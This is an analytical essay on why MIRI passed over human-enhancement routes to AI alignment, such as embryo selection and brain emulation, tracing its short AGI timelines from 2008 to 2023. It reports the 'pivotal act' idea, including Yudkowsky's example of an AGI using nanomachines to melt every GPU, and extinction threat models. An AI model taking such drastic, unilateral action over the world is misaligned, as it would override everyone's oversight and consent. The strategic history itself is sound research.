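# How short AGI timelines drove MIRI's dismissal of human-first routes to alignment

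## What it means to enhance humans first, and what MIRI is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger advanced artificial intelligence poses to humanity. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such an AI safe. Its president, Nate Soares, previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*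 with Yudkowsky. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 50 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. MIRI expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, partly because computer hardware has advantages over the brain. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas a bigger human brain would have to fit through the birth canal.

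Alignment means getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers intend, without catastrophic side effects. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks even this is hard, mainly because the makers cannot learn from failure. They must get alignment right before they first run an AI capable of killing everyone. He grants that people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

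He thinks the hundred years would not be enough without the retries. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that a community of "non-upgraded" researchers, given a century, would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end. Those researchers might avoid that mistake if they had better judgement.

### From an enhanced person to a safe AGI

A human-first route is a plan to raise human intelligence before anyone builds AGI and to leave alignment to the enhanced people. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, by comparing alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows, but alchemists reliably fooled themselves, and they think today's alignment researchers are about as bad at telling the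 two apart. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might get to the point where the ideas they expect to work do work. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that something close to this ability already exists, since he arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made the effect plain.

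Enhancing humans first might go like this, though the dates are invented. In 2035 doctors enhance an embryo, and the girl who grows from it becomes a better scientist than anyone alive in 2026. By 2060 she has learned the field and joined a few hundred others like her. They throw out most of the alignment proposals they inherit because they see flaws the proposers missed. Over the next twenty years they work out how an AI comes to have its goals, well enough to know before they switch one on whether it will do what they intend. In 2080 they build an AGI based on that theory, and it does what they intended on the first try. This scenario also requires that nobody else build an AGI before 2080.

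The lead time of a route is the number of years until it produces people able to do the alignment work, including any years they spend growing up. In this story, the lead time is 34 years from 2026, and the twenty years of research are additional.

Many AI researchers would rather hand the work of solving alignment to an AI. The researcher Richard Ngo raised that possibility with Yudkowsky in a published online conversation from September 2021. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considers more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. Enhanced humans would avoid most of this difficulty, because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a group of engineered geniuses might try to seize power. It proposes starting with visibly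 altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

Several technologies might produce such people. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects research on the biological ones and on brain-computer interfaces.

- Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a working computer model of a particular person's scanned brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of 2014 notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the three technologies it needs: a sufficiently detailed scanner, software that turns the scans into a model, and hardware to run the model.
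- Embryo selection means choosing among a couple's IVF embryos by genetic prediction of a trait. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that become eggs and sperm.
- Enhancement of adults would change people who have already grown up, for instance by editing genes in the living brain or by connecting the brain to a computer.

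### The pivotal act

By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the research programme they had begun in 2017, and they were looking for other plans. Yudkowsky's view of how AGI would arrive determined what a plan had to achieve. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. During that period they could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level, but afterwards too many others would have it.

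The same month, Yudkowsky described the sequence to a group of anonymous invitees. In it, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would get AGI first. Unless somebody stole the code at once, another developer would have it about a year later. If that developer was the AI company Anthropic, it might hold back too. But two years on, the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He could not see how the world would survive past that point, since one careless actor would be enough to destroy it.

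On this view, restraint by the leading laboratories only delays the destruction of the world. *AGI Ruin* allows one exception, a complete halt to progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth, but in 2021 Yudkowsky did not think the world would ever do this. So whoever had AGI first would have to use the time before others caught up to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. MIRI calls a single act that achieves this a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He said that he was not proposing to do this, and had picked it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

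He also argued that a weak AI could not perform a pivotal act. If humans could stop all other AGI projects unaided, they could do it now, and he knew of no way. An AI strong enough to do it for them would be strong enough to kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. MIRI therefore could not use a pivotal act to avoid the alignment problem, because the makers would still need to align their AGI well enough for one enormous task before time ran out.

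The term also has a wider sense, in which enhancing humans can itself be a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site for alignment theory, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its list of candidates includes enhancement strong enough to make the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does an expensive method that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and does not work reliably on people who are already very smart. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 would be borderline. People have often missed these distinctions because, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most of them picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

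Arbital also describes a case in which a limited AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each could do a century of work in less than four days. The entry counts this as pivotal because it would greatly improve the researchers' odds, even though they might still fail. It is not a human-first route, though, because someone has to build the AI before anyone can be uploaded. Without such an AI, ordinary scientists would have to develop emulation themselves, and their years of work would count toward the lead time.

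*AGI Ruin* uses "pivotal act" in a narrower sense, which excludes a few hundred brilliant people because their existence does nothing to stop a careless laboratory. The two-year window opens when the first AGI arrives, and an embryo created then would be only a toddler when it closed. The enhanced people would have to be at work long before the first AGI, or somebody would have to keep it from arriving.

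### Four grounds for rejecting a human-first route

The obvious explanation for MIRI's passing over such a plan is its AGI timelines. (An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives.) But there are at least four grounds on which someone might reject a human-first route, and only some of them have anything to do with dates. A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let L be the lead time, W the years of work the enhanced people then need, T the years until AGI would otherwise arrive, and D the years by which anyone can delay it. The route succeeds in time only if

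L + W ≤ T + D.

One objection is that the route is too slow. L and W are finite, but together they take longer than the time left before AGI. In the story above, they add up to 54 years. Someone who expects AGI in 15 years would expect the plan to finish 39 years too late, and the window after the first AGI makes up at most two of those years.

A different complaint is that nobody can make the route work at all, in which case L is infinite. The 2014 notes on Bostrom's book mention such an argument by the physicist Richard Jones, who holds that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate the brain down to the level of molecules. An engineer who says only that a technology is very far off is complaining about slowness instead.

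Even if the technology works, the people it enhances might still not solve alignment, which would make W infinite. The gain in intelligence may be too small, as with the unreliable 5 IQ points, or the problem may be too hard even for people well beyond Einstein. W could also be finite but large, since Yudkowsky and Soares think that many enhanced researchers might need years or decades. They do not expect such people to win a race against the AI industry.

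The last ground for rejecting the route is that it needs a delay nobody can obtain. Someone who holds this view may think well of the technology and the people it would produce, but believes that D will stay close to zero. Yudkowsky argued similarly about delay in general in 2021, when an anonymous invitee asked whether public fear could slow AI research. He asked whether this would gain three months or perhaps two years, and what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end anyway. Another participant pointed out that public hostility had probably held back the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility had blocked the good uses along with the bad and had driven the science into other countries. He feared that officials would treat public fear of AI as a reason to build it first. A human-first route is one possible answer to his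 question about what a delay is for, since the extra years would produce better researchers. But it needs decades, and he doubted that anyone could get more than two years.

A rejection of a route depends on timelines if changing the AGI date alone would reverse it. The 54-year plan, for example, fits if T is raised from 15 to 60 years. No value of T is long enough for a route with an infinite L or W, so a person who rejects emulation as physically impossible, or who thinks enhanced researchers would fail however long they had, should give the same verdict whether AGI is due in 2030 or in 2130.

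Real forecasts spread probability over many dates, so shifting a forecast changes the chance that the inequality holds and may weaken a verdict without reversing it. The "all else fixed" assumption may also fail, because research on a route may itself bring AGI closer. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe include a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's algorithms and leads rapidly to an unaligned AI modelled on them. Work on emulation may therefore reduce both L and T.

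It is harder to tell whether someone rejects enhancement because it is too slow or because they expect no delay, since the inequality adds T and D together. A 39-year halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more powerful AI, would make the plan viable just as a forecast 39 years later would, so by the test both rejections rest on timelines. We can separate the two reasons by checking whether someone changed their view of enhancement when their hopes for a halt rose but their forecast stayed short. MIRI is such a case, since it came to support human enhancement once it was calling for a halt.

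## What MIRI wrote about enhanced humans up to 2022

### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky (2008) compared AI with human enhancement in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* and favoured working on AI. At the time, MIRI used the name "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence with good goals. People could try to build one directly or wait for enhanced humans to do it. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who often argued with MIRI's staff on LessWrong, quotes the end of the comparison at length in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011).

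Yudkowsky suggests that building a mind from scratch may be easier than enlarging one that evolution has already made. He compares this to making something the size of a Boeing 747 fly, where building the aeroplane may be easier than inflating a bird.

If AI is naturally far more difficult than enhancement, he argues, the enhanced people will come first anyway, and early work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, somebody will build it while the world waits for enhanced people, and "the wait could be fatal". He concludes that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a fairly small range of cases.

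This argument is about how Yudkowsky should spend his own time. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans appeared and built a Friendly AI before anyone else did, and that people who hoped for this would probably have to work hard to speed up augmentation technology. He said they would find it difficult to convince him to slow down, but he did not try to talk them out of their own efforts.

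The main objection here is that enhancement may be too slow. He gives no date for either technology, and the objection requires only that AGI arrive first. It still depends on timelines, because enhancement would arrive first if AGI came late enough.

He had two other worries that extra time would not remove. One was that enhancement might be too weak to affect the risk of extinction, which is the "little use" objection. The other was that enhancement might itself be dangerous, and he said he would have to ask seriously whether Friendly AI should come first. This second worry falls outside the four grounds, since someone could hold it even if enhancement were quick, effective and certain to arrive before AGI.

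He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans. He wrote that he might switch jobs if there was a technique that was easier and safer than AI and still powerful enough to matter.

Dai disputed the claim that work on Friendly AI would do no harm. If an unsafe AI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans, and a Friendly AI is much harder, then work on Friendly AI would take resources away from enhancement and make an unsafe AI more likely to come first. Dai seems to be right. In both of Yudkowsky's cases, nobody's effort changes which technology comes first. Effort does change it in a close race, so his region is small only if a close race is unlikely.

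### Wei Dai's case for enhancement first

Dai assumes that humanity will eventually want a friendly superintelligence, because a world with nothing smarter than today's people is unlikely to stay stable for billions of years. Whether to build one now depends on how hard that is. If it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is no point in starting without them.

He suspected that there must be a threshold of intelligence below which the chance of building a Friendly AI is negligible. Humans seemed to him just barely smart enough to build a superintelligence of any kind, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level were enough to build a safe one. He also guessed that the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident first rises and then falls with the intelligence of the builders, because people well below the threshold cannot build anything dangerous and people far above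 it avoid the mistake. If so, the researchers of 2011 may have been close to the level of intelligence at which that risk is highest.

He proposed instead to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at von Neumann's level, which he put at an IQ of 180 or more, and to try to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. He reported that Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for enhancement first, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed.

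One commenter guessed that the post's opponents, probably including Yudkowsky, would repeat the objection that enhancement is too slow. They would say that once people can build unsafe AI, economic and political pressure will get it built within a few decades, and that building smarter humans is "likely not fast enough". Dai replied that building a Friendly AI was not likely to be fast enough either, because it must be at least as hard as building an unsafe one. He argued that the difficulty of enhancement has no such link to the difficulty of AI, so enhancement at least has a chance of coming first. He added that a group trying to build an AI is badly placed to campaign for delaying AI, and may leak its ideas or provoke competitors.

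Dai thought the choice mattered only if AGI was less than about a century away. If AGI took longer, he expected enhanced or uploaded people to arrive without a push. So the case for investing in enhancement is strongest if AGI arrives late enough for enhanced children to grow up, but too early for the technology to mature without that investment.

### A faster plan

MIRI's competing plan was to build a Friendly AI itself. In a video first hosted in 2011, Yudkowsky described his work as figuring out how to build one and then doing so, according to a history of MIRI's strategy posted in the discussion under Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He said that somebody had to do this, and that it would be his institute.

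Years later, Dai wrote that he had disagreed with MIRI in 2011 mainly because he thought it was too confident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. If he is right, MIRI had a reason for passing over enhancement that is not among the four grounds. It may have thought that enhancement would work, and even that there was time for it, but still preferred a plan that would finish sooner.

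That is one side's memory of an argument, and it does not fit everyone at MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, wrote in 2013 that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier job of building an unsafe AI, so he was hardly predicting quick success. But he also doubted that more intelligence was the solution. He thought that if normal smart people failed, it would probably be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either rises predictably with IQ above about 140. This is the clearest statement by MIRI's staff before 2020 of the objection that enhancement would be of little use.

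Muehlhauser was more concerned that a powerful enhancement technology would probably spread widely and speed up science and economic growth in general, including AI research. He leaned, sadly, towards the view that a slower world had a better chance. To take invented numbers, if alignment would take 60 years and AGI 30 at the present pace, and enhanced people double the speed of both, alignment takes 30 years and AGI 15, so AGI still comes first. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up AI, or if the enhanced people recognise the danger and hold AI back.

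A commenter in the 2025 discussion made the same objection more bluntly, arguing that today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them would probably reach the same disaster sooner. Longer timelines would not answer this objection. However, Muehlhauser noted that other MIRI staff, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of his points.

### Whether emulation could come first

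MIRI's staff studied emulation separately. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an undated talk from this earlier period, Anna Salamon asked whether the world would be safer if emulations arrived before AGI. The talk was based on joint work with Carl Shulman.

She thought it probably would. The makers of an emulation would know roughly what it cared about, unlike the makers of an AI. Running emulations at a thousand times human speed would also turn a four-year lead, like the one the United States had in building a nuclear bomb, into four thousand subjective years for designing safety measures. But emulation would not be a stable stopping point, since emulated researchers could also design an AGI, and could do it faster.

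Salamon was most uncertain about whether anybody could make emulation come first. Of the three technologies it needs, computer hardware is hard to speed up. She thought the neuroscience for interpreting the scans was the most likely bottleneck, and that extra research money might help there. But progress on any of the three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain, and she did not know whether L or T would fall faster. She concluded that whether to accelerate the research was at least worth investigating.

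Around the time of Dai's post, people at MIRI said publicly that a human-first route would probably be an improvement if it were feasible, but they doubted that enhanced humans would arrive before AGI.

### AGI before any other technology

MIRI took a position on that order in a strategy it published in November 2017. MIRI started from a good long-term future and worked backwards to what someone would have to do now.

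MIRI argued that humanity needs a "stable period", in which it can think without being in danger, before it makes any irrevocable decision about its future. To reach it, somebody must first end the "acute risk period", the years in which one group's AGI could destroy everyone. MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this, though the passage does not list them. It considered AGI the most likely way to get one of these technologies soon enough, because it expected "AGI to be developed before any other (meta)technology" that could do so. The practical aim was therefore a minimal aligned AGI, with just enough capability to end the acute risk period.

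MIRI suggested that decision-makers might develop better judgement, insight and reasoning skills later in the plan, during the stable period, and that humanity might then solve the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI.

This is stronger evidence for the timing explanation than anything in the 2008 chapter. MIRI was now speaking as an organisation, and it stated as an expectation the order of arrival that Yudkowsky had offered as one of two possibilities. It said that the other technologies would be late, not that they were impossible or would not help. But it made the claim about a whole category of technologies, and gave no checkable lead time for emulation or embryo selection.

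### The deadline of December 2020

MIRI (2020) announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Soares was unsure whether the cause was his staff's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. One reason for losing hope, he wrote, was that the work was going too slowly given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that it was better to give up a slow project than to continue it without a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems.

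MIRI then said that it might house a range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, or carry insights from the failed programme into later plans. None of these plans involved enhancing humans. The same update also describes an attempt to make ordinary researchers more productive. During the pandemic, many of the staff had moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they felt that the work went faster, and MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley permanently.

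MIRI offered the list as a set of examples and was still generating new strategies, so the omission of enhancement does not show that MIRI had rejected it. But the omission helps to test Dai's explanation. If MIRI had passed over enhancement mainly because it trusted its own research to succeed quickly, one would expect enhancement to become a higher priority in 2020, after that research failed. In public, at least, it did not. The deadline explains this better, since Soares considered the existing project too slow after three years, and a project that begins with the birth of a child would take even longer.

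However, the deadline alone does not settle the matter. MIRI did not say in 2020 what it thought of enhancement, though its leaders may have discussed it privately. Anyone who thought a longer wait was possible could have responded to the deadline by trying to postpone it.

### What a delay was for

Yudkowsky's remarks of September 2021 show that he did not expect humanity to coordinate to delay AGI. He told his anonymous invitees that he did not see a way out through hard work alone, and that the main difficulties were technical. One participant objected that this sounded more like a coordination failure, since humanity could survive by agreeing not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a civilisation so well coordinated that it shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to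 do that. He said humanity had a technical problem relative to any level of coordination he found remotely plausible.

That is the fourth ground, the belief that no one can obtain the necessary delay, and Yudkowsky applied it to every plan that needs a long one. It also explains why he could call the problem technical when the participant called it social. If a 50-year delay were available, it would make sense to ask what sort of people should do the technical work. He was thinking about two years at most, and in that time the work would have to be done by researchers who already exist.

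He cared about delay, though his question about what it would be for may suggest otherwise. He complained that researchers were using up a common resource, the time remaining before AGI, by publishing results to earn status and higher salaries, and he wanted DeepMind to let its staff keep discoveries private without losing promotions. He also wrote that a world that ends in a year is better than one that ends immediately, and added "Maybe the horse will sing", from the joke about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

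Yudkowsky objected that the proposal to frighten the public had no "visualized victorious endgame", meaning that nobody had explained how humanity would survive. Ten years earlier, Dai had offered such an ending, in which the delay lasts until the children of an embryo-selection programme are old enough to work. Yudkowsky's objection therefore does not apply to a delay with that purpose, but his low estimate of how long a delay public fear might produce still counts against it.

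The exchange also contains his most direct comment on human genetics from this period. He said that public hostility had blocked the good uses of genetic modification along with the bad. His point was that nobody can steer public fear, and he regarded the loss of the good uses as a harm. Nothing in the reply suggests that he thought genetic enhancement would fail or should not happen. If anything, he was describing another obstacle to it, because the same hostility that makes a delay hard to target also makes any genetic route take longer.

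### The search for something to do with an AGI

In the same month Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo. The framing of the debate left little room for human enhancement, because Yudkowsky was looking for the least dangerous pivotal act that an AGI could perform. Ngo asked whether an AI might make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky did not rule it out. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said that people in that world could plausibly, though not certainly, reach safety by building a shallow system that found the proof by memorising a vast number of mathematical patterns. If proving theorems were enough for any pivotal act, theorem proving would immediately become the obvious research to pursue.

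He was therefore willing to consider very odd plans, as long as they ended in something that stops the world from being destroyed. But the conversation starts when AGI becomes possible, and someone who asks only what to do from then on won't propose embryo selection, even if they think highly of it.

Yudkowsky's two best-known essays of 2022 are no more explicit about human enhancement, and neither makes a case against it. In the April essay usually called "Death with Dignity", he announced that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and proposed that people work to raise the small chance of survival a little and call the improvement dignity. In *AGI Ruin*, two months later, he wrote that a funder could not expect great alignment work from paying famous geniuses in other fields five million dollars each, partly because they might do much worse without the quick feedback those fields provide.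 That warning is about people selected for success in something else, and it doesn't imply that people with greater ability than any living genius would also fail.

### Emulations after the danger

Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, came closer to the subject in online comments in 2022. MIRI had just released an old draft of Yudkowsky's, and a reader asked about the state of MIRI's research. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were discouraged. He said their projects had produced something, but they thought AGI timelines were too short relative to the rate of progress. He cautioned that neither had reviewed his account.

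The reader preferred a more ambitious plan. Before AGI arrived, researchers would work out how a superintelligence could determine and do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. They would then spread that knowledge so widely that whoever built the first AGI would know what to do with it. Bensinger asked how long the reader's AGI timelines were and said he could imagine endorsing a plan like that if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he thought it very unlikely to be even 100 years away.

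A member of MIRI's staff considered a slow plan, rejected it, and volunteered that a much later AGI date could change his answer. This comes close to showing that his rejection rested on timelines. It also shows that people at MIRI consciously judged slow plans by when they expected AGI. The plan was theoretical research, though, so this does not prove that he would have treated embryo selection the same way.

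Bensinger mentioned emulation in the same discussion. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity, once it is out of danger, should take a long time to reflect on what to do with its future. Bensinger thought their timescales were far too long. He wrote that with fast-running emulations, people could finish the whole reflection in a few calendar years without cutting corners or taking serious risks. This reflection would happen in the stable period after a pivotal act, so his emulations would arrive too late to help align the first AGI.

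Earlier writing had also treated emulation as a product of AI. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in the field, includes the question of which problems biological humans must solve themselves and which they can leave to a successful Friendly AI, perhaps with the help of uploads that the AI creates. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers also come from a limited AI. People who think of emulation as something an AGI will provide have no particular reason to list it among the ways of preparing for AGI, so they can leave it out without having decided that it would be useless.

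The 2017 strategy makes clear that the underlying judgement is still about timing. If MIRI had expected emulation to arrive decades before AGI, it would have had no reason to place emulation only after a pivotal act.

The comments also suggest that MIRI saw a use for better minds. Bensinger listed two kinds of people MIRI wanted to hire. The first, "by far the top priority", was people who could come up with promising new alignment ideas, and such people seemed to be rare. If exceptional researchers were what MIRI lacked most, it had an obvious reason to want more of them born, unless it expected to need them before they could grow up.

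### Whether "dismissal" is the right word

The most direct verdict on embryo selection from these years may be favourable. In an online discussion, apparently in 2022, someone quoted Dai's 2011 proposal and asked whether some organisation should put serious resources into it, in the hope that AI timelines were still long enough. The questioner thought this could raise the chance of survival by at least a few percentage points. The reply was "Sure, why not. Sounds dignified to me." Yudkowsky probably wrote it, since "dignified" alludes to his April essay.

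Someone else in the discussion suggested that alignment organisations pay for IVF and genetic scoring of the embryos as an ordinary workplace benefit. Another participant doubted that anyone could get government permission and then raise children to do safety work in time for them to contribute. Others replied that embryo selection was already legal in the United States and needed no permission, but nobody had an answer to the objection about timing.

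If Yudkowsky wrote the short reply, then when someone suggested embryo selection to him directly in 2022, he thought it was a respectable thing for somebody to try. He offered no money, staff or further thought, as one might expect from someone who believed the plan was sound but almost certainly too late.

The 2008 chapter is similar. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai presented Yudkowsky as often overconfident about strategy. Another participant, who was working almost exclusively on plans that pay off after several decades, replied that Yudkowsky's rejection of enhancement was "pretty tepid" and that he had openly disclaimed confidence in it. The participant added that in practice one person can seriously work on only one or two things, so choosing to work on AI is weak evidence of how firmly someone has rejected the alternatives.

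That seems a fair reading of Yudkowsky, but it is too lenient on MIRI, because an organisation can neglect an option without arguing against it, with much the same result. Dai had presented MIRI's circle with a specific alternative in 2011, including a mechanism, a reason to expect it to help and a role for delay. When MIRI looked for new strategies in 2020, it did not include that alternative among its published examples.

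"Dismissal" is therefore accurate only in a weak sense, because MIRI's staff set the human-first routes aside and left them off the list but rarely argued against them. None of the statements here treats enhancement or emulation as physically impossible. In 2013, Muehlhauser doubted that higher intelligence would help much and feared that it would speed up AI, but he noted that not all his colleagues agreed. Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks are mostly about the lack of any worthwhile delay. From 2008 to 2022, the recurring reason was that AGI would probably come first.

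MIRI did not explain its reasoning for that claim in these documents. It did not compare the lead time for embryo selection or emulation with an expected date for AGI, so a reader cannot tell whether it thought the human-first routes would arrive five years too late or fifty.

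## When MIRI expected AGI to arrive

Between 1999 and 2023, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI gave a few dates for AGI. These dates are the values of T in the inequality, but they do not all refer to the same event, and by 2021 Yudkowsky no longer wanted to name a year.

Yudkowsky's first date was his most definite. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for the "transcendence" of a seed AI, meaning an AI that improves its own design, was 2020. He quotes this against himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he also mentions a T-shirt he had spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career and did not obviously learn from the mistakes. That is a reason to distrust his dates, but it matters less for explaining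 MIRI's choices, which depended on what he believed, whether or not he was right.

### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200 in return, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. At face value the odds are even, since each man stands to gain or lose $100. But $100 invested at 5.5 per cent above inflation would also double by 2030, so Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

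The bet is about extinction, so Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface in 2030, even if AGI arrives in 2027.

Yudkowsky explained in the same comments how the bet came about. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won every bet he made, so Yudkowsky had the humorous idea of getting him to bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky stressed that this did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for.

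That aside is better evidence of his timelines than the money is. It suggests that in 2017 he thought AGI might well come in the 2020s, though it gives no probability. Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted $250 on the same terms. People can have many reasons for not taking a bet of a few hundred dollars, so this shows little about what the others believed.

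### Soares's 85 per cent

Soares gave the clearest number in 2021, when he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent in a response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report was about a somewhat different kind of system, which makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. An AI could meet that description without matching humans at nearly everything, so Soares may have been estimating the arrival of something slightly easier to build than AGI as defined here.

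He listed six reasons for going above 80 per cent:

- The distance AI had covered since 1970 seemed greater than the distance left, even if progress did not speed up.
- Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers. Nearly all of those barriers had fallen, and nobody could name concrete ones to replace them.
- In the history of invention, experts point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away. AI no longer looked like that, though he granted that a technology can look close when it is still a little way off.
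- He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but he would not be shocked to learn of one. The news might come in 2, 10 or 20 years.
- Forecasts based on computing power seemed too cautious to him, because he did not expect an AGI to need as much computation as a brain, and new insights might also help.
- AI had recently advanced fast. When he adjusted his expectations so that good and bad surprises would be equally common, he ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress.

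Soares did not give a median, but if the chance of AGI were the same every year, 85 per cent over 49 years would put the median at about 2039. His figures of 2, 10 and 20 years fit that reasonably well.

He also gave a 15 per cent chance that AGI would arrive after 2070 or never. He didn't say how much of that came from the technology proving hard and how much from somebody stopping it. Most AGI forecasters likewise predict when AGI will actually arrive, T + D, without saying how much delay they have included. MIRI's allowance for delay is fairly easy to guess, since Yudkowsky expected two years at most.

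### Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year

By December 2021 Yudkowsky considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he had never tried to make himself name a median date, because he feared that a stated probability would be stupider than his intuitions. He also thought dwelling on AGI timelines was bad for people's mental health. But he admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

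Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, gives different reasons for disliking such numbers in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He says people copy one another's probabilities and form shallow camps around them. A single number, he adds, also mixes what the forecaster understands with what the forecaster doesn't. For example, Benson-Tilsen has no idea how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years, though that affects when AGI arrives.

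These are fair points, but the refusal makes Yudkowsky's view hard to check or use. "Well before 2050" fits a median of either 2030 or 2042, and a plan that would be ready in 2038 looks hopeless if the median is 2030 but reasonable if it is 2042. Readers have since argued over whether he made a prediction at all. In the discussion of *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, one participant said it was bad manners for him to attack other people's clear forecasts when he had published none. Another replied that the 2021 sentence was clear enough and took it to mean a median of about 2040.

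Yudkowsky argued that even people at the leading edge of a technology usually fail to see it coming until it is about two years away. He concluded that anyone without secret knowledge should choose a policy that needs no more than two years' warning. This is a severe requirement for a human-first route, because people would have to start the work without knowing whether they had time to finish it.

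### Eight years, or twenty-five

Rob Bensinger was less reluctant. In a 2022 exchange under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), he called AGI very unlikely to be even 100 years away and said that most of his probability was on scenarios like "it's 8 years away" or "it's 25 years away", which would be roughly 2030 or 2047. A child conceived in 2022 would be about seven in the first case and about twenty-four in the second. Bensinger was speaking for himself, and he meant the two numbers as examples, so they don't show how he divided his probability.

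The only figures for MIRI's staff as a group come from an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, which used a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years (about 2032) and the mean was 14.6 years (about 2038). Most of the researchers answered less than ten years, but one answered 52, which raised the mean considerably.

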